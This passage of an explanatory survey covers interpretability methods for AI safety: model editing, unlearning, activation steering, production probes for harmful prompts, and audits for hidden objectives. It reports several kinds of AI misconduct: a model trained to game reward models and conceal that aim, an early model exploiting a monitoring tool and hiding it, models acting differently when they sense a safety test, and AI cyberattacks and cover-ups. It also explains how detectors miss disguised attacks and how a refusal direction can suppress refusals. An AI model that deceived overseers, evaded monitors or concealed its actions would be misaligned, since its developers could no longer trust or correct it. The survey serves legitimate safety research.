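Tracing did help show where to edit at a coarser scale. It pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. Park and Jo found that editing also worked best at that token in masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanks over several steps instead of working from left to right. Edits at later tokens worked much worse. The best layers overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying them.

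They then found that edits to these models failed much more often when the new answer was several tokens long. The standard test hides this because about 98% of its answers are a single token for the main model they studied. The editor had searched for v* with the whole answer blank, but the model fills in the answer piece by piece. After it has written "Inter", it is in a state the edit didn't account for. Including these half-finished answers in the search restored most of the lost performance, so knowing how the model generates text was more useful here than knowing where it stores the fact.

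In an ordinary model nobody knows for certain where a fact is stored, so a poor result may mean that location doesn't matter or that the tracing was wrong. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the locations themselves. They taught language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters the phone numbers, email addresses and other details of invented people. They split these people into six groups and let training on each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible parameters. They then tested unlearning methods on these models.

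Existing methods for erasing information from a model did well when judged by the model's answers, but they mostly changed the wrong parameters, and attacks could bring the information back. When Boglioni and colleagues targeted the parameters that actually stored the information, even a simple method erased it thoroughly and withstood the attacks.

This is more compatible with Hase and colleagues' findings than it seems. Location should matter more for erasing a fact than for overwriting it, because an editor can override a fact from one place but has to deal with every place that holds it to erase it. Hase and colleagues did test erasure, but they judged it by the model's answers, which don't show whether a fact was deleted or only hidden. However, *LACUNA* confined the facts to known parameters from the start, and ordinary training may spread a fact so widely that there is no small set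 of parameters to find.

Some methods try to find the parameters responsible for a particular concept or capability. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, which uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features of an unwanted concept, such as making bombs. It then finds the columns of an MLP layer's output matrix that contain those features and rewrites them with the features reversed. They report that PISCES reduces accuracy on the concept almost to chance and damages other knowledge less than earlier methods did. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling particular attention heads removes some whole capabilities.

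### Whether the model believes the edit

A model that has really learned that Messi moved to Miami should also change its answers about which city he trains in. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) measured how deeply models had learned a new fact by checking whether it affected reasoning several steps away, whether the model maintained it when challenged or asked to examine its own answer, and whether the model's activations represented it like a genuine fact.

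Neither editing located parameters nor stating a fact in the prompt implanted the fact deeply. Further training often did, using documents that a language model had written as if the fact were true. This method requires no knowledge of where the model stores anything. However, implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile, and the model represented them differently from real ones.

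### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering changes a model's activations, h, by adding a direction, v, multiplied by a strength, α:

new h = h + αv

A common way to find v is to average the activations for examples of the desired behaviour and subtract the average for examples of the opposite. If polite replies average (3, 1) and rude ones average (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). Adding v with a strength of 0.5 changes activations of (1, 1) to (2, 0.5). Researchers can also take v from a sparse autoencoder's feature, as Anthropic did with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

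Steering can strongly affect whether a model refuses requests, and it can make a model less likely to abandon a correct answer to please the user. But steering along a single direction may change several features at once, so Barez and colleagues caution that successful steering doesn't explain how the model produces the behaviour.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. It tested two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The models had to answer an ordinary instruction while working in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, was relevant to the instruction, and was fluent.

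The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which heavily penalises a low score on any of them. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any measure gets 0. The researchers tuned each steering method on half of the instructions, trying up to 14 strengths, and scored it on the other half.

| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
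| Prompting | The instructions, which another language model writes | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a trained adjustment | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | All parameters | 0.676 |
| LoRA | A small set of added parameters | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one direction learned from labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along the difference between two averages | 0.239 |
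| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along one feature's direction | 0.165 |

Prompting did best by a wide margin, and its lead was larger on the bigger model. The sparse autoencoders did badly even though the concepts came from their own lists of features. Wu and colleagues counted LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it also works by changing activations, so the results don't count against every intervention on internals. Most of the methods that did worst found a direction without training it to change the output.

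The study also tested how well each method could recognise a concept in text. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, scored 0.940, where guessing would score 0.5. Steering with the same probe's direction scored only 0.098. Choosing sparse autoencoder features for how well they recognised a concept made steering with them slightly worse, at 0.157. A direction that reliably detects a concept may therefore be almost useless for making the model produce it.

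*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers an explanation. Most features respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, and only a few do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the autoencoders' scores. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features using tags from posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. With the new labels, steering scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline but still below prompting. The labels were also simpler, which seems to have raised prompting's score too, so the comparison with the old LoRA score slightly favours feature steering. Jørgensen and Hansen think feature steering is more useful for research than for products, because it amounts to "controlled damage" to the model.

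### Copying what a prompt does

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked why prompts work so well. They ran a model on the same response with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods add the same amount at every token.

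They therefore let the strength depend on the activations:

new h = h + α × λ(h) × v

Here λ is a small function that is zero where the model should be left unchanged. It was trained together with the direction to reproduce the prompt's effect at every layer.

The new method outscored prompting on both Gemma models, by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger. It also did better than prompting at giving three other models a personality trait such as flattery, when Heyman and Vandeputte compared equally coherent answers. Results were mixed for formatting instructions. On the larger Gemma model, prompting succeeded 85.7% of the time and the best steering method 71.9%. Combining the two succeeded 93.1% of the time, but made answers less coherent on some other models.

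This is probably the best recent case of understanding leading to better control. Heyman and Vandeputte measured one thing that an effective method did internally and found that earlier steering methods had assumed something different. They didn't have to explain the whole model to do this.

### Side effects and other languages

AxBench measures damage only to relevance and fluency. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. When they averaged these side effects, no steering method produced more of the intended concept than prompting did without also doing more damage.

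That includes Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which raised the concept score on the larger model by 1.30 points out of 2 but lowered the other abilities by an average of about 12% of their scales. How much these side effects matter depends on the use. Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed those gains. Yang and colleagues therefore suspect that the model's concepts are entangled, so that changing one changes others.

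They also applied steering developed in English to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table compares the smaller model's results with and without steering.

| Method | Gain in concept score, English / other languages | Loss of relevance, English / other languages | Overall gain that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 92% |
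| Heyman and Vandeputte's method | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 92% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 46% |

The intended effect carried over well, but the damage often grew. Someone who checked only whether the concept still appeared would have missed this. Barez and colleagues also report that steering often weakens on tasks that differ from the examples used to find the direction, and recommend it as a supplement to other methods.

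### Changing a model without understanding it

Prompting requires no knowledge of a model's internals, and fine-tuning requires very little. Filtering the training data doesn't require a trained model at all. Barez and colleagues describe a project that removed material related to biological threats from the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it. Filtering is expensive, and a model with internet access could still look the information up, but this result is stronger evidence of lasting removal than most edits can provide.

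People can also intervene on a model's internals with very little understanding of them. Researchers found a direction for refusal by testing candidates from different layers and token positions and choosing the one that worked best. Anyone with a model's parameters can use such a direction to suppress refusals without knowing how the model decides what to refuse.

Intervening on internals may still have a safety advantage over prompting. Users can override or get around a prompt, and models may stop following their instructions in long conversations. A change to the activations doesn't depend on the model continuing to follow instructions. AxBench didn't include users trying to defeat the steering, so prompting's lead there may not hold against an attacker.

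People can therefore change models a great deal while understanding almost nothing about them. Knowing where a fact or concept appears in a model has often been a poor guide to changing it. Understanding has helped, though, when it explained why a particular intervention failed. Park and Jo used such an explanation to repair their edits, and Heyman and Vandeputte used one to improve steering. These experiments used fairly small models and measured changes in behaviour on samples of inputs, so none showed that a behaviour could never occur.

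## Audits and detectors that read a model's internals

People who can't rule out a behaviour may still be able to detect it. They need an internal signal that usually accompanies the behaviour, and they need to know how often the signal is wrong, but they don't need a proof about every input or a full account of how the model works. Google already runs such detectors on Gemini, its main AI model, and Anthropic uses internal evidence to investigate models that have misbehaved.

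### How a probe works

The simplest such detector is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. At a chosen layer, the model represents each token of a prompt as a list of numbers, x. The probe multiplies these numbers by its own weights, w, and adds up the results:

score = w · x

The probe then averages the scores over the whole prompt and flags the prompt if the average is above a threshold. Suppose each token's list of activations has two numbers, the weights are (2, −1) and the threshold is 1. A token with activations (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and one with activations (0, 1) scores −1. A prompt with two tokens of the first kind and one of the second averages 3, so the probe flags it.

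To find the weights, researchers collect prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and adjust w until the scores separate the two groups. They can therefore train a probe to detect only things they have examples of. Confirmed examples of an AI secretly working against its developers are harder to collect than examples of people asking for help with a cyberattack.

Probes cost very little to run, because the model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at less than a ten-thousandth of that of having a language model check the same prompts.

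As AxBench's steering results suggested, a successful probe shows that the activations contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it.

### Plain probes against sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could improve on plain probes for detecting harmful prompts. They expected an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that reads every activation can depend on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples, but one that reads only a few autoencoder features should have to use features that represent harm.

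The task was to recognise harmful requests to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, even when a jailbreak disguised them. The team also made some harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a harmful passage contained. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises the probes hadn't seen.

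On the new prompts, the linear probe scored 0.999 out of 1. A probe limited to the single best autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The linear probe itself got worse when it read the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

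The autoencoders did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the features that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected this before training the final probes, so the autoencoders contributed to the linear probe's score. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler tools could do this kind of debugging about as well.

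Smith and colleagues then gave lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders. They still thought autoencoders were worth using to explore mysterious behaviour, where nobody knows in advance what to train a probe to find.

### A 99% detector and a million episodes

In an invented example, an AI system handles a million episodes (conversations or tasks), of which 100 are bad. A detector flags 99% of the bad episodes and 1% of the harmless ones.

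| Illustrative numbers | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad episodes | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless episodes | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All episodes | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The detector misses one bad episode and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If a second, slower reviewer with the same error rates examines everything flagged, and its errors are independent of the detector's, it flags about 98 bad episodes and 100 harmless ones, few enough for people to read them all. The second check helps much less if the same things mislead both.

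The detector misses one bad episode, and nobody knows which one. A proof that no episode in the set can be bad would rule out such a miss, provided its assumptions were true. One miss hardly matters if the bad episodes are spam, but it matters a great deal if they are attempts by an AI to copy itself out of its developer's computers.

The 99% figure usually comes from tests. Suppose the detector catches all 300 bad examples in a test. If it missed 1% of such cases, it would have had only a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of catching all 300, so its true miss rate is probably below 1%. This reasoning works only if the bad episodes in real use resemble the test examples, as though both came from the same pool.

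If they don't, the estimate can be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose half of the 100 bad episodes are of a new kind that the detector catches only 10% of the time. The detector then catches about 55 of the 100 and misses about 45, but the total number of alarms falls only from 10,098 to about 10,054, which looks like ordinary variation.

### Attacks inside very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues found a failure of this kind when they built probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on attacks placed among huge amounts of ordinary code. The harmless prompts they built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the share of attacks each detector missed. The team selected the "windowed" probe for further work, and the last column gives the results for a language model that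 reads and judges the prompt.

| Kind of attack | Averaging linear probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Request inside a very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Request that develops over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Request with a known jailbreak | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Request rewritten as a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

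The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. For example, an attack of 20 tokens that each score 5 would average 5 on its own. Among 900,000 tokens of code that each score −1, the average would be almost exactly −1, and the probe would not flag the attack.

Using the highest score instead of the average solves that problem, but the longer a harmless prompt is, the more likely it is that some token scores highly by chance. One probe that worked this way missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The windowed probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages, which kept false alarms on harmless long prompts to 1.2%.

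The team could make this repair because it knew that long prompts would be a problem. Training on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost. No detector did well on attacks that another AI had rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. The estimate is least reliable against these attackers because they look for cases the tests left out.

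Smith and colleagues' score of 0.999 was also for unfamiliar prompts, but those were unfamiliar in wording and source rather than length. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different models and requests about cyberattacks are unusually hard to tell from legitimate security work. Still, a detector that works on one kind of unfamiliar prompt may fail completely on another.

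Google has deployed probes based on this research on Gemini. The study found that it works best to have the probe classify the clear cases and a language model classify the rest. When the probe sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair had a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

### The search for a planted objective

Unlike a probe, which is built to detect a problem that someone has already described, an audit starts without a description of the problem. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which one group planted an objective in a model and four teams tried to discover it.

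The planted objective concerned reward models, the AI systems that grade a chatbot's answers during training. The first group invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. The group taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models really made these mistakes and trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also exploited the other five, which was good evidence that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just 47 habits. The group also trained it never to admit to this aim.

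The auditing teams knew nothing about the training. After a period of open investigation, they received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that could search a sample of the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed.

The three successful teams all found the small part of the data that taught the model about reward models' mistakes. After that, they could read the full list or ask the model for it. They used several methods to get there:

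- **Conversation.** They catalogued strange answers, such as chocolate in sushi. When they asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.
- **Putting words in its mouth.** They began the model's answer for it with a supposed private note about what not to mention. Sometimes it continued by saying that it should avoid mentioning reward models.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** They gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. One of these led to the incriminating documents.

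The fastest team used the third method, and one researcher needed only 90 minutes. Anthropic later found the incriminating documents equally well by entering the same sentence into a semantic search, which finds documents with a similar meaning. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly, so connecting them did not require looking inside the model, although at first it had seemed to.

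The autoencoders had the advantage in a harder test, where the auditor has only a chocolate omelette recipe and wants to know why the model wrote it. Searching the training data for the recipe finds only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote it were about reward models' mistakes, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is better evidence than a feature's label alone because it connects the suspected motive to the behaviour.

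Four teams are too few to show much about which method is best in general. The experiment's central clue may also be unrealistic, since real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with a model. In 2026 researchers gave the same kind of model to AI agents with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. These agents found the root cause more effectively than agents without the tool, and they could succeed without the training data. That removes the first experiment's main limitation, though someone had still planted the objective and knew the right answer.

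### Internal evidence in the system cards of 2026

When a company audits a model before releasing it, nobody knows the right answer. Companies describe these audits in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists two uses of internal evidence.

The first concerned misbehaviour that an early version of the model had tried to cover up. The model found a way to exploit a file-monitoring tool and called its trick "sneaky". As it did so, features that researchers had labelled "rootkit/backdoor", "software vulnerabilities" and "malware/trojan trigger mechanisms" became active.

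The model was working on an exploit at the time, and the same features might activate on text that only describes exploits, so these labels may be less damning than they sound. The semantic search in the auditing experiment was ambiguous in the same way. The features add information only if they reveal something that a careful reader couldn't learn from the model's actions and words.

The second use meets that standard more easily. In about 6.5% of the turns in Anthropic's audits, the descriptions of the model's activations indicated that it treated the situation as a safety test, although nothing it wrote suggested this. Someone reading only the transcripts could not have counted these cases. They matter because if a model behaves well because it treats the situation as a test, the test is a poor guide to how it will behave in use. However, the 6.5% figure depends on the accuracy of the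 descriptions, and the tool's training doesn't explicitly reward accuracy. As a separate measure, Anthropic also used directions for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring and pretended alignment.

Earlier work by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 went beyond measuring test awareness to altering it. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that simple steering had worked better there than more complex methods, and he named the work as one of the examples that had persuaded him to change his team's approach.

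### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Nanda, who co-authored both of Google DeepMind's probe studies, had argued earlier in 2025 that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI. He was answering the common argument that only interpretability can show whether a sufficiently clever AI is honest, because the AI can say whatever its testers want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. He had once accepted this argument. His response came shortly after Amodei published his hopeful case for interpretability.

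Nanda agreed that outward behaviour is weak evidence about a deceptive AI. He objected that people were overlooking equally serious weaknesses in the evidence from inside:

- The tools miss things, and nobody has a list of a model's true features to check them against.
- Models seem to contain some clean structure and a long tail of messy, half-learned rules. He guessed that deception would be in the clean part, but couldn't be sure.
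- An AI might learn to arrange its computations so that a particular tool can't read them.
- Finding signs of deception is informative, but finding none says little, because the researchers may have missed them.

The last point matters most to anyone who wants a guarantee. To show that a model contains no deceptive circuit, researchers would need to know how much of the model they have to understand, and Nanda didn't know whether that was 90% or 99.99%. He took "high reliability" to mean roughly a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He thought no existing approach, internal or external, was on course to provide that for an AI much cleverer than people, though he was less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

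He wanted people to use interpretability as one layer of defence among several. A weak layer is still useful if it fails in different cases from the others. If two detectors each miss one bad episode in ten, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred, but if they miss the same episodes, the second adds nothing. Probes take little compute, so they could serve as a first layer that triggers slower checks, which is roughly how Google's combination works.

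### The case for complete understanding

Some readers of this argument still thought complete understanding was the right goal. One replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, which would remove any deceptive circuit in the other 0.1%. Another suggested using what researchers had learned to build a new model from parts they understood. Both ideas resemble Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace a network with code, and both avoid Nanda's problem of proving a negative, because nobody has to search the part they throw away.

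The difficulty is getting anywhere near 99.9%. A critic of the reply estimated that existing explanations account for 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they describe. Nanda added that a readable replacement can carry hidden information in the exact values of its activations, and that many pieces that make sense separately may do something unexpected together. He mainly doubted whether anyone could do the work at all.

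A percentage can also mislead people about how much they have understood. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data for which the researchers knew every true feature. Three of four leading kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. An auditor who saw only the 71% figure would greatly overestimate how many features the autoencoder had found.

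Other replies argued that less than full understanding could be enough. One held that auditors need only tell whether deception is increasing or decreasing from one model to the next, which is a much easier question. Another pointed out that companies work hard to make a chatbot's answers sound friendly, so its internals may be more reliable evidence than its words. This is plausible as long as developers don't also train the model to look good to the detectors that read its internals, which would teach it to evade them.

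Nanda expected that reading a model's written reasoning would be an easier way to catch problems than interpretability. A critic who otherwise agreed with him doubted this would last, because future models might reason in ways that people can't read.

### The 2026 survey and Anthropic's new priorities

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask, "Does understanding how models work actually make them safer?" They think mechanistic interpretability can support editing, steering and monitoring, and they want people to combine it with behavioural tests, as one methodology among many. But they say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods can handle the failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

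They also describe how interpretability could make AI less safe. A partial or mistaken explanation can give people false confidence, a method that worked in the laboratory can fail in use, attackers can exploit what researchers learn, and the work takes money and people away from other safety research. Google would have run into the first two problems if it had relied on the short-prompt results of the linear probe, which missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

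This caution fits the evidence from probes and audits. Detectors do well when researchers have many examples of what they want to detect, and audits have found an objective that someone had planted. Researchers have not tested either method fairly on an AI that developed a hidden aim by itself, because they have no agreed example of one.

Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on problems that have already appeared. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey lists three areas of work: monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and doing basic research on how models think and generalise.

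Work in the first area responds to a change in the models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The critic's doubt about written reasoning was therefore well founded. Monitoring may have to rely more on internal detectors, even though they are no more reliable than before.

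The second area is the investigation of real incidents. According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led it to act that way. They avoid the many false alarms that a detector produces, because they already know which episode was bad. They can also rerun the episode with a suspicious feature switched off and see whether the model still acts the same way.
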